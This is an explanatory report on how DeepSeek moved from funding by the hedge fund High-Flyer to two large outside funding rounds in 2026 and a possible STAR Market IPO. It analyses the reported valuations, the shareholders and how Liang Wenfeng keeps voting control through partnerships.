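# DeepSeek's move from a lab funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer towards a stock-market listing

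## What was DeepSeek while High-Flyer paid for it?

The hedge fund High-Flyer was the only funder of DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou, China, for its first three years. In 2026, DeepSeek began to take money from outside investors. Two unnamed people told Reuters that it has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO*, 2026). At the start of December 2026, DeepSeek's shares did not trade on any exchange, and no application to list them was publicly known.

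### High-Flyer's business

A hedge fund is a private investment pool for wealthy people and institutions. In a quantitative hedge fund, mathematical models and automatic trading programs, rather than analysts, choose what to buy and sell. Liang Wenfeng, who studied AI at Zhejiang University, co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, after the founding team had experimented with automatic trading for about seven years. The firm's chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, explained its method in a June 2020 interview, available in English in Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*. High-Flyer feeds share prices, trading volumes, economic figures and any other data it can put into structured form into neural networks. The networks predict how each share's price will move over a set period, and the system uses the predictions to build a portfolio and place orders. If the predictions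 are good, the portfolio beats the market. Lu thought China was a promising place for this method because so many of its traders were individuals acting on emotion, which leaves patterns that a model can learn.

The manager of such a fund earns most of its income from two fees, a yearly percentage of the money it manages and a share of the profits. It also earns the return on any money of its own in the funds. In Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026), Li Minghong, an investment director at another Chinese fund firm, estimated High-Flyer's 2025 revenue at more than $700 million, assuming a 1% management fee and a 20% share of profits. High-Flyer managed a little over 70 billion yuan, or about $10 billion, so the management fee would come to only about $100 million. Nearly all the rest of Li's estimate is the profit share, which High-Flyer would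 not receive in a losing year.

High-Flyer's funds returned 56.6% on average in 2025, compared with 30.5% for Chinese quantitative funds overall. That placed it second among Chinese quantitative managers with more than 10 billion yuan. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek founder’s High-Flyer ranks among China’s top hedge-fund firms* (2026) gives the same 56.6%, but both figures come from a ranking by the consultancy PaiPaiWang, so the second is not independent support. PaiPaiWang counts only products for which managers share data, and that pool shrank in 2025 after regulators tightened disclosure rules. The 56.6% is consistent with the averages for its parts, which were 58.6% for two products under the co-founder Xu Jin and 56% for eight under Lu.

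High-Flyer first acquired AI chips for trading. In October 2016 it placed its first trading order generated by a deep-learning model, using graphics processors (GPUs), and by the end of 2017 it had applied AI models to almost all its strategies. According to High-Flyer's own history, single machines then became too slow to train the models. The firm set up an AI research company in 2019 and built a computing cluster, Fire-Flyer I, with 1,100 accelerator cards for about 200 million yuan. By 2020 more than half of its 120 staff worked on AI, IT or research, and about 70% of yearly revenue went back into research and development, Lu said.

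The next cluster, Fire-Flyer II, was much larger. It cost about a billion yuan and held some 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), its engineers reported 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 system at roughly half the usual construction cost. Liang began buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, according to Ma (2025) in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*.

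Liang told Yu Lili (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, his first public interview, that quantitative investing alone would need only a few cards, and that High-Flyer bought the rest out of curiosity about how far AI could go. He compared the cluster to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play. Lu had given a business reason three years earlier, saying that larger models and faster testing would produce better trading strategies. The usage figures fit both accounts, since the fund used most of the cluster but had capacity to spare. In one year of Fire-Flyer II's operation, High-Flyer counted 56.74 million GPU-hours of work, 27% of which were idle capacity that it turned over to research support.

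### A separate company for research

High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It named the new organisation DeepSeek in May, and the company was formally registered in July, according to *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (China Newsweek, 中国新闻周刊, 2026). Some of the early staff were on loan from the fund. Liang wanted a separate company because the models had no direct connection with finance.

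DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek would do "research and exploration" and would not rush into applications. He said that someone could copy an existing model from published papers in a few training runs, but that research requires many experiments and comparisons, and therefore more computing power and better people. He added that if asked for a commercial justification, he probably could not find one.

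In May 2023, Liang said that High-Flyer's research budget would pay for DeepSeek. He added that the fund gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity and could redirect some of that if necessary. But he called High-Flyer "one of our funders" and said that he was talking to others. The venture capitalists he had met were uneasy about paying for research. They needed an exit, a sale or listing that would turn their shares into cash, so they wanted products soon. DeepSeek seems to have looked for outside money at this point and found nobody whose terms fitted, although it later became known for refusing such money.

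In July 2024 Yu, who wrote for the Chinese business outlet Waves, interviewed Liang again and asked whether he planned to raise money, mentioning press reports that High-Flyer meant to spin DeepSeek off and list it. Liang replied that there were no financing plans "in the short term". He said the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips to China, and had never been money. He added that more investment did not bring more innovation, since otherwise the big firms would already have a monopoly on it.

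Liang's published answer in 2024 did not address the question of a listing, so it contains no promise against one. That the question came up shows that the idea of a DeepSeek IPO is at least two years older than the hiring of CITIC. The closest he seems to have come to such a promise is in an unconfirmed transcript of a 2026 meeting with investors, described by Liu Xiaojie (2026) in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*. In it, Liang told the investors that he had not started the company for the sake of the capital markets or a listing. DeepSeek did not answer Liu's request to verify the document. Even if the transcript is genuine, the remark does not rule out a listing.

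DeepSeek also always did some business. It publishes its models as open weights, which means anyone can download a trained model's numerical parameters and run the model on their own machines. (Most press reports, and Liang himself, call this "open source".) It also sells access through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model that DeepSeek runs. Customers can therefore use the model for free if they supply the hardware and engineers, or pay DeepSeek to run it for them.

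Liang told Yu that DeepSeek set the price of its API at cost plus a small margin. In May 2024 that meant customers paid 1 yuan per million tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) for DeepSeek-V2, about a seventh of the price of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. One reason for the low price was a new design for the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to the others, which cut its memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual figure. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all lowered their prices in the following weeks. Yu described DeepSeek as profitable, presumably on the service itself and before the cost of research. Liang said he had not expected customers to care so much about price, and that selling cloud services was not the main aim.

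Liang Wenfeng said flatly that DeepSeek would keep its model weights open. He thought the company lost nothing by publishing, because secrecy could hold rivals off only for a while, and its lasting advantage was a team that had learned how to invent things. He also said that researchers liked to see others build on their work.

### V3, R1 and V4

V2 had made DeepSeek known among specialists. V3, released in December 2024, earned it a reputation for doing a great deal with little money, because the company put the computing cost of the final training run below $6 million. Some rivals doubted that figure, which leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, followed in January 2025 and made DeepSeek famous. Within a week, more than 20 million people a day were using the company's service, China Newsweek reported.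 The success of its free app set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters profile reprinted by Fidelity. The final version of V4-Flash, released on 31 July 2026, was much better than its predecessor at multi-step tasks and far cheaper than comparable products, which renewed the company's standing with software developers. By October, DeepSeek had moved on to V4.1-Flash, according to Kong Yuexin (2026) in *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑*.

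### What one fund's money allowed, and what it could not do

With High-Flyer paying, DeepSeek had no outside shareholder to satisfy and no revenue target to meet, which gave its staff room to explore. Liang told Yu in 2024 that anyone on the team could use chips in the training cluster without approval and bring in interested colleagues. The attention design behind V2's low price started as one young researcher's idea. DeepSeek formed a team around it, which took months to make it work.

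A former intern, to whom China Newsweek gave the pseudonym Chi Yu, described the same habits from a junior position. Chi joined in July 2023 as a first-year doctoral student in reinforcement learning, which trains models through trial and reward. Nobody at DeepSeek was working on it then, and Liang asked Chi to teach him the subject. Chi then led the development of the company's first software framework for it, and Liang assigned more researchers to help once the framework had proved useful. Chi recalled that each person had a great deal of computing power because there were few staff. Both accounts are favorable to DeepSeek, and one is the founder's own, but the company's conduct after R1 supports them. It gained tens of millions of users while Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba were fighting for such users, yet it made no serious effort to keep them or earn money from them, which would have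 been hard to explain to venture investors.

The same arrangement made DeepSeek's budget depend on how one fund performed in one stock market. High-Flyer managed about 100 billion yuan in 2021, so the 70 billion it managed in early 2026 was at most a partial recovery. In early 2024, when a rush to sell small companies' shares hit Chinese quantitative funds, its products were down 9.5% on average for the year to date, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Pekingnology quoted. Their average return since 2016 was then about 13% a year, far below 56.6%.

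High-Flyer has since become more exposed to the market. Until 2024 it also offered market-neutral products, which offset their shareholdings with bets against the index so that returns depend only on picking the right shares. Bloomberg reported that it gave those up that year for funds that simply hold shares and try to beat the index. Such funds do well when Chinese shares rise, as in 2025, and badly when they fall. In July 2026, during a worldwide sell-off in AI chip shares, only one of High-Flyer's nine products avoided a loss, according to Channelchek's *DeepSeek’s Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund*. Chinese quantitative funds had broadly recovered their losses by August.

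The size of High-Flyer's income limited DeepSeek more than its volatility did. Channelchek put High-Flyer's assets at 80 billion yuan that summer, but this was money under management, most of which the firm could not simply spend on DeepSeek. It could spend its earnings, which, if Li's estimate is roughly right, came to something over $700 million in an exceptional year, before the fund's own costs. DeepSeek's first outside fundraising, in June 2026, brought in about $7.4 billion, ten times as much. High-Flyer's budget could support a small research group with a cluster it already owned, but the firm could not have matched the 2026 fundraising in any year on record.

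Because High-Flyer funded DeepSeek, the lab's shares also had no price set by outside investors buying in or by daily trading on a stock exchange. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Options are worth something only if the shares rise above that price. As China Newsweek pointed out, DeepSeek's employees could not easily tell what their options were worth. They also had no obvious way to turn them into cash. Meanwhile, rivals were offering DeepSeek's researchers salaries with a clear value.

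## Why did DeepSeek turn to outside money, and how much did it raise?

By April 2026, some of DeepSeek's senior researchers had reportedly left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and other rivals, and the company had begun talking to investors. The Information broke the news in *China's DeepSeek is Raising Money for First Time, At $10 Billion-Plus Valuation*. Five people told the outlet that DeepSeek wanted at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion or more, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *DeepSeek reportedly weighs first external fundraising as AI competition intensifies*. DeepSeek planned to use the money to expand its computing capacity and help it keep key researchers. By the end of October, it had reportedly raised about 156.5 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in two rounds.

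DeepSeek has not confirmed these sums. Outsiders can check them only against China's company register and the disclosures of listed companies that had to tell their shareholders about investing in DeepSeek.

### The first round

According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek's reported valuation rose during the talks from $10 billion in mid-April to $20 billion within three weeks, and to between $45 billion and $50 billion by 6 May. By then, DeepSeek reportedly wanted to raise as much as $7.35 billion. According to the May reports, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state fund behind the country's biggest chipmakers, was leading the round. However, the fund is not among the investors that Chinese media later listed, and the state's share of the first round was very small.

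The round closed in mid-June at about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) noted at the time that neither the company nor its investors had confirmed it. Liu's *DeepSeek真实估值浮出水面？* (2026) lists the reported contributions. Liang Wenfeng put in about 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG Capital paid about 3 billion each, and two more investment firms, Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang, about 1.5 billion each. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state vehicle, added 980 million. Gordon's *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (2026) reports that the commercial investors accepted shares without votes and agreed not to sell them for five years.

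DeepSeek invited only a few institutions, and not all of them accepted. One investor who had taken part in the talks told Liu that DeepSeek's abilities were among the best in the world, but that it disclosed too little for a full judgment. The missing information included how the company would make money and how its shareholders would eventually recover their investment.

In July the company register listed two new shareholders: an investment partnership with 8.52% of the company and the state AI fund with 0.28%. The partnership pools investors' money and holds the DeepSeek shares for them. Tencent owned more than 33% of it, CATL and an affiliate about 17%, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG about 10% each, according to Eastmoney (东方财富网), in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Those proportions are consistent with the partners' reported investments, which total about 30 billion yuan.

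Liang's 20 billion yuan is harder to find in the register. Ye (2026) reported in *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* that the partnership and the state fund took up all the capital DeepSeek added in July, while Liang's direct holding fell from 34% to 31.01%. Liang may have paid the money in earlier, or without taking new shares for it. Either way, the 31 billion yuan from outsiders is better documented than the total of 51 billion.

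### The price of the first round

A pre-money valuation is the price investors put on a company before their money goes in, and a post-money valuation adds that money. The best evidence on DeepSeek's first post-money valuation comes from listed companies that bought tiny stakes through funds.

On 16 July, the bag maker Korrun disclosed that it had put 40 million yuan into a Monolith fund, which had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek. That price values the whole company at about 351 billion yuan, according to Securities Times (证券时报) in *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026). The supplement maker By-Health disclosed a 0.04% stake for 130 million yuan, which implies a valuation of 325 billion yuan.

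Liu attributed the difference mainly to rounding, and the arithmetic supports this. Any stake between 0.035% and 0.045% rounds to 0.04%, so By-Health's disclosure fits any valuation from about 289 billion to 371 billion yuan. That range includes Korrun's much more precise figure of 351 billion yuan, which is the better one to use. The table compares it with figures reported in the press, including those in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) and *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026).

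| Valuation in the first round | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 351 billion yuan ($52 billion) | Korrun's disclosure, as calculated by Securities Times |
| About 325 billion yuan | By-Health's disclosure, with a rounded stake, as calculated by Liu |
| About 330 billion yuan | Reports from mid-June, cited by Liu |
| More than $50 billion | The Information, cited by TMTPost |
| Roughly $50 billion | Fan and Li, for Bloomberg |
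| Nearly $60 billion (about 400 billion yuan) | Unnamed people, cited by Jiang |
| 400 billion yuan | Market rumour, which Ye rejected |

### A second round, a leak and a pause

Liang had started planning a second round before the first one closed, according to a report by The Information that the newsletter chinaaidispatch summarised. Under the looser terms planned for this round, investors could buy shares directly, and DeepSeek would open a channel for foreign currency, with the Middle East as one target. By mid-July the company was in talks at a pre-money valuation of about $70 billion. One of Jiang's sources said the second round came so soon because the first had admitted only a few backers and others still wanted to invest.

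In May, Liang spoke online to the first group of investors for four hours. In July, an apparently leaked PDF that purported to be the transcript began to circulate on the Chinese internet. The next day, The Low Down, a newsletter from the firm Momentum Works, published a translation of selected questions and answers. Momentum Works cautioned that its source was unofficial and that Liang had not confirmed it. Bloomberg could not verify the document.

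There is some reason to think that the text comes from a real meeting. The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* recounted a Bloomberg report, published while the first round was still open, that Liang was telling investors he would put AGI ahead of short-term revenue and keep releasing open models. The leaked text contains similar statements. It also looks like transcribed speech, because what seems to be one name appears in one place as "MILES" and in another as "MIS", which Momentum Works took to mean DeepSeek's software for reinforcement learning. However, a forger could have worked from the press reports, and even a genuine recording would not guarantee the wording of any one sentence, especially in translation.

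On 25 July, Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek had suspended the second round. It had verbally told some prospective investors that they would not be signing in the coming days as expected. People familiar with the matter said this was partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments, and gave no other reason. The comments that spread most widely were about DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's lag behind the United States. Both topics are awkward for a company that is subject to American export controls and had just taken money from a Chinese state fund. That may be what bothered Liang, but this is a guess, and he may simply have objected to someone in a small, hand-picked group passing on a private conversation.

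On 4 August the business magazine Caijing reported that DeepSeek had resumed the paused round and was seeking 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan. The company and its investors now hoped to proceed quietly. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*, which relayed the report, put the interruption at about a month, but Caijing's story came only ten days after Bloomberg's.

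### How large the second round was

In September DeepSeek was finalising a $7.5 billion round, according to The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that the round was complete at $15 billion, double the earlier figure, as TechNode noted in *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). The Information later reported that nearly 30 investors had paid 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.8 billion, according to Zhidongxi's Chinese-language article *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

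DeepSeek registered the change on 17 November. According to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*, in TMTPost's Chinese edition, a second investment partnership with 31 new partners now holds 17.265% of the company. The register does not show how much the partners paid for the shares. The 105.5 billion yuan figure and the widely repeated post-money valuation of 615.5 billion yuan both come from press reports, as Liu (2026) notes in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*.

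Both numbers can be checked against the register. Tencent owns 9.5653% of the partnership, so if it paid 10 billion yuan, as reported, all the partners together paid about 104.5 billion. The partnership holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, which values the whole company at about 605 billion yuan ($90 billion). The increase in DeepSeek's registered capital leaves room for another new stake of about 0.16% outside the partnership. At the same price, that stake would cost about 1 billion yuan, the amount the state AI fund reportedly invested this time. Subtracting the resulting total of 105.5 billion from 605 billion gives a pre-money valuation of 500 billion, the figure Caijing reported in August. This supports the reported sum but suggests that the valuation of 615.5 billion is about 10 billion too high.

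CATL's funds invested 10 billion yuan, the same as Tencent. By the same arithmetic, the investment arms of China Mobile and CITIC Securities, which is reportedly DeepSeek's IPO adviser, paid about 8 billion each. Monolith put in 7.5 billion and a fund linked to China Life about 5 billion. The smaller partners include the phone maker Vivo, the delivery company Meituan, the carmaker Geely and a fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC. Another 13 listed companies back Monolith's fund, including the tea-shop chain Mixue and Zijin Mining, according to Yang (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*.

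State-owned investors supplied about 27% of the second round, compared with 2% of the first. Government-linked investors have become more active across Chinese AI, making more than 140 deals in 2025 compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018, according to research by the data firm PitchBook cited by Fortune. In the leaked transcript, Liang said the government "won't give me a single cent". That may still be true in the sense he seems to have meant, because these investors were buying shares and expect a return.

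DeepSeek could be selective about its investors. Yang reported that it vetted the people and companies behind each fund, and rejected one backer that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Investors who asked for better terms mostly heard that there was no room to negotiate, and they received little material about the company. Backers from the first round had priority. One state investor stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through the kind of partnership DeepSeek was using. Investors seem to have got few of the looser terms reported in the summer, since all 31 newcomers on the register hold their stakes through a partnership, much as in the first round.

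### Did DeepSeek need the money?

Gordon argued in July that DeepSeek did not really need outside funds, because High-Flyer could pay for years of AI research. But The Next Web argued that training runs on DeepSeek's scale had become too expensive for even a profitable hedge fund. Neither cited a budget to support its claim, and DeepSeek has not published one.

Gordon is probably right about DeepSeek as it was in 2024, when it was a small research group. Liang reportedly put almost $3 billion into the first round, about four times High-Flyer's estimated revenue for 2025, so he evidently had more money available than one year's fees.

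But DeepSeek was planning to expand from developing models alone to a business that combined models, computing power and chips, according to Securities Times. It was building its own data centre in Inner Mongolia and designing an inference chip, which runs a finished model for its users. The chip was meant to make DeepSeek less dependent on Nvidia and Huawei, according to The Decoder, which also pointed out that selling access to very large models at very low prices requires a lot of money.

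The first round's growth from the $300 million discussed in April to 51 billion yuan also suggests that paying for computing power became its main purpose. To give staff options with a believable value, DeepSeek only needed an outsider to buy some shares at an agreed price, and $300 million would have been enough for that. DeepSeek may have raised part of the extra money simply because investors were offering it.

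Liang, however, reportedly told the investors in May 2026 that chips were harder to obtain than money. He reportedly also said that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the American labs' computing power, and that this explained the gap between them. He had already blamed the chip ban in 2024. If he is right, the case for raising 50 billion yuan is weaker, because DeepSeek cannot turn the cash into computing power if it cannot buy enough chips.

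According to Zhidongxi, The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target during the second round partly because the prices of Nvidia's high-end chips kept rising. That reason makes sense only if DeepSeek expected to get some of those chips. It could also spend more on Chinese hardware, since its V4 models run on chips from Huawei and Cambricon as well as Nvidia's. However, DIGITIMES Asia cited reports that adapting V4 to Chinese chips had contributed to its delay.

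The Information's other reason for the doubling was fear of an AI bubble. A company that expects investors to lose interest has reason to raise money while they are keen, whether or not it can spend the money yet. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* instead attributed the higher target to overwhelming demand. Both explanations can be true, because the demand allowed DeepSeek to build a reserve without weakening its terms.

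Liang also said, in the translated part of the transcript, that DeepSeek could not afford high-quality data on the American scale. This data consists of examples that skilled people have written or checked, which labs use to improve a trained model. He said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data themselves. Yet when an investor asked whether the new funds would go into this work, Liang replied that the existing capital was enough to expand as fast as possible, and that the bottleneck was time. The two answers are consistent if "existing capital" included the round that was then being raised. In that case, though, DeepSeek did not need to raise twice as much again a few months later to pay for data.

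The plans for data centres and a chip are enough to explain the first round. The second seems at least partly meant to protect DeepSeek in case chips become more expensive or nobody wants to buy AI shares.

### What an IPO would add

A listing would bring DeepSeek new money only from any new shares it sold. The Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT raised $8 billion in its STAR Market IPO in July, according to Gordon. An offering of that size would add about a third to the $23 billion that DeepSeek has already raised privately. DeepSeek raised about twice that amount in its second round, without public accounts and on terms it set itself.

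The proceeds would matter more if DeepSeek meant to match the spending of its largest rivals. One investor at the May meeting spoke of leading AI companies each investing on the scale of $100 billion. Two private rounds do not come close to that, and neither would an IPO the size of CXMT's. The chip shortage would also limit DeepSeek long before it had spent that much.

A more lasting benefit of listing is that DeepSeek could raise money again later. A listed company can sell more shares to a much wider group of buyers, at a price the market has already set. Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese AI developers that listed in Hong Kong in January, were raising large sums again by July to pay for computing power and commercial expansion, Securities Times reported. This would help little if an AI bubble burst, because DeepSeek would have to give up more of the company to raise the same amount, just when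 private investors were also pulling back. But it is still a reason for DeepSeek to list while prices are high.

Outsiders can't judge how soon DeepSeek will need more money. When Korrun disclosed its investment, it left out DeepSeek's assets, revenue and profit, saying they were commercial secrets.

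## Who controls DeepSeek, and would a listing change that?

Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek. He owns about two-thirds of the company, and one of his firms votes almost all the shares that outsiders have bought. A listing would give public shareholders some legal protection against him and some votes, but on present numbers too few to overrule him.

### How Liang kept the votes

Liang prepared for outside investors by increasing his direct stake in DeepSeek. In April 2026 the company raised its registered capital, the nominal sum that sets each shareholder's percentage in a Chinese company, from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Liang took up all the new capital, which raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, according to Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority to change a company's charter, alter its capital, merge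 it or dissolve it, so anyone with more than a third of the votes can block these decisions.

That direct veto lasted about three months. Liang's own holding fell to 31% in July, when the first-round investors came in, and is now about 25.6%, calculated from the register. He controls the company mainly through partnerships.

The first round's commercial investors, including Tencent, hold their stakes through a limited partnership called Hangzhou Chengli. As limited partners, they supply the money and share any gains, but Chinese partnership law does not let them run the partnership's business or act on its behalf. Its manager, Hangzhou Chengce, runs the partnership and votes its entire holding in DeepSeek. Liu reported that Liang owns 99% of Chengce, which gives him control of those votes.

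The Information reported that the investors promised not to sell for five years. Reuters relayed the report but could not verify it. JRJ's *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026), another account of the same report, adds that the investors did not expect board seats. The company register confirms who manages the partnership, but the lock-up and the board seats depend on private contracts that nobody has published.

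A founder who sells a tenth of a company normally gives up about a tenth of the votes. Under this arrangement, Liang's share of the profits shrinks with each sale, but he still votes the new shares as well as his own. Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip*, cite a source who linked his control to the 20 billion yuan he put into the round himself. That money may have paid for the shares he took in April, but it does not explain how he came to vote Tencent's shares.

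### The exception for the state AI fund

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund got different terms. According to the report that Reuters relayed, the fund bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, can vote them and has no lock-up. The register supports the claim of a direct purchase, since it lists the fund as a shareholder in its own name, with 0.28% after the first round.

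Early reports wrongly named the chip industry's "Big Fund" as the round's leader. The AI fund is easy to confuse with the Big Fund because the Big Fund's third phase was one of the AI fund's founding partners in 2025.

The AI fund does not seem to have paid extra for its rights. It reportedly invested 980 million yuan for 0.28%, which values DeepSeek at about 350 billion yuan, nearly the same valuation at which the partnership's investors bought shares without votes. The fund's own rules may have required it to hold shares directly. Yang reported that another state investor stayed out of the second round for a similar reason.

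With 0.28%, the fund cannot win or block any vote, but its right to information may matter more. Company law entitles a direct shareholder of a company like DeepSeek to read the minutes of shareholders' meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports, and to ask to see the account books. A limited partner in Chengli has no such right against DeepSeek because it is not a shareholder. The government can also influence DeepSeek without owning shares, including through its power over whether the company may list.

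### The second round's terms

The second-round partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, has the same manager. Zheng (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that its investors also have no votes. It is unclear whether they accepted the five-year lock-up, because news reports mention it only for the first round and DeepSeek has not explained the terms.

Zhidongxi's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) shows how little money the manager needs to contribute. Before the investors joined, Chengyan's registered capital was 6,000 yuan, of which Chengce had supplied 5,000 yuan (83.33%). Afterwards the total was 3.44 billion yuan and Chengce's share was 0.0001%, which fits an unchanged contribution of 5,000 yuan. Chengce still manages the partnership, so it votes DeepSeek shares for which investors paid about 104.5 billion yuan. Liang gave up his direct share of Chengyan when the investors joined,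 but this did not affect his control.

Most of the round's state-owned investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, invested through Chengyan, so their money added very little to the state's voting power.

Some investors are even further removed from DeepSeek. Yang reported that DeepSeek required certain companies to join a fund run by an investment firm, and the fund then joined the partnership. The question-and-answer site Zhihu, for example, invested in a Monolith fund that owns 7.174% of Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to Eastmoney. The Monolith fund therefore indirectly owns about 1.24% of DeepSeek, and Zhihu has only a part of that. Monolith has no vote, so even if a Zhihu shareholder persuaded Zhihu and Monolith to oppose a DeepSeek decision, Monolith could not vote against it.

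### How much the outsiders own

Dividing the new money in a funding round by the post-money valuation gives the stake the investors bought. Dividing the newly issued registered capital by the total registered capital after the issue gives the same answer if the investors all paid the same price and the figures are right.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Reported money over reported valuation: 105.5 billion ÷ 615.5 billion yuan | 17.14% |
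| All new registered capital: 3,471,211 ÷ 19,918,707 yuan | 17.43% |
| Chengyan's part of it: 3,438,974 ÷ 19,918,707 yuan | 17.265% |

The exact capital figures come from IT Home's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), and Chengyan's part comes from Zhidongxi. The first result is too low because it uses the overstated valuation. With 605 billion yuan instead, it comes to 17.4%, in line with the register. The second result is higher than the third because it includes the 32,237 yuan of capital that probably went to the state AI fund.

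Rounding can hide this discrepancy. The exact figures do not confirm the valuation of 615.5 billion, but the rounded ones in Yicai Global appear to, because a rise in capital from 16.5 million to 19.9 million yuan makes the new capital 17.1% of the total. Several Chinese reports also give a 21.1% increase, which is the new capital as a share of the old total and not anyone's stake.

The same method gives every owner's stake. Ye reported the stakes after the first round, and the November increase diluted them all by the same proportion, assuming nobody sold shares in between.

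| Shareholder | Stake | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, an older partnership | 49.7% | Its manager, presumably under Liang's control |
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 25.6% | Liang |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second round) | 17.3% | Chengce, which is 99% Liang's |
| Hangzhou Chengli (first round) | 7.0% | Chengce |
| State AI fund | 0.2%, or 0.4% if it took the extra shares | The fund |

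Outsiders therefore own about 24.7% of DeepSeek but control at most 0.4% of the votes. Tencent is the largest outside owner, holding about 4% through the two partnerships.

Control of DeepSeek depends heavily on who runs Cheng'en, which held 99% of the company before April. Without Cheng'en's votes, Liang has 49.9%, just short of a majority. IT Home puts his total economic interest, direct and indirect, at 67.42%, which implies that he owns about 84% of Cheng'en. That share would have given him 84.3% of DeepSeek before April, 89.5% after the April increase and 67.4% now. Caproasia's *China $20 Billion AI Startup DeepSeek Co-Founder Liang Wenfeng Increased Share Capital* (2026) supports the estimate with an older figure of 84.3%. It gives this as his total after the increase, but the figure fits only his stake before it.

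Liang probably controls Cheng'en's votes because he owns most of the partnership, though majority ownership doesn't guarantee that he manages it. The remaining 7.9% of DeepSeek belongs to Cheng'en's other partners, whom none of these reports names.

### What the exchange's rules would allow

The STAR Market's listing rules, as revised in 2025, let a company list with shares that carry up to ten votes each. Shareholders must approve the arrangement by a two-thirds majority before the listing, and a company that lists without it cannot add it later. Only directors who have contributed greatly to the company, or entities they control, may hold these shares, and together they must own at least 10% of the company's voting shares. The cloud company UCloud was the first to list this way, in 2020, with founders' shares that had five votes each.

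The exchange limits what holders can do with the extra votes. Each of their shares carries only one vote when shareholders change the charter, appoint or dismiss independent directors, choose the auditor, or decide on a merger or dissolution. The shares become ordinary shares if the holder dies, sells them or stops being a director.

Liang would keep control without any of this. If DeepSeek issued new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, he would control about 89.6% of the votes, assuming he runs Cheng'en. Even if both funding partnerships broke up and handed their shares to their investors, he would still have 67.8%, slightly more than the two-thirds needed for the biggest decisions. In that case, he would lose the two-thirds majority only if the offering exceeded about 11.5% of the company.

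The partnerships also give Liang votes without the limits attached to extra-vote shares. Chengce would vote Tencent's indirect stake on all matters, including the choice of auditor, and the exchange's rules would let it keep those votes if Liang left the board. Small shareholders might be better off if he dissolved the partnerships and took extra-vote shares instead, though with two-thirds of the ordinary votes he would still win most ballots.

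Chinese regulators look through a partnership of this kind to the investors behind it. DeepSeek would have to identify them and show that none is secretly holding shares for someone else. A company with more than 200 shareholders before its IPO also needs special clearance. If a partnership exists only to hold shares, each of its partners counts towards that limit, while a regulated fund normally counts as one shareholder. The two funding partnerships have fewer than 50 partners between them, so the limit looks manageable. Founders of many STAR Market companies vote their employees' shares through partnerships, and the exchange accepts this. It is much less usual for a founder to vote a quarter of a company on behalf of Tencent, CATL and China Mobile, and the exchange might ask whether those investors can ever replace the manager.

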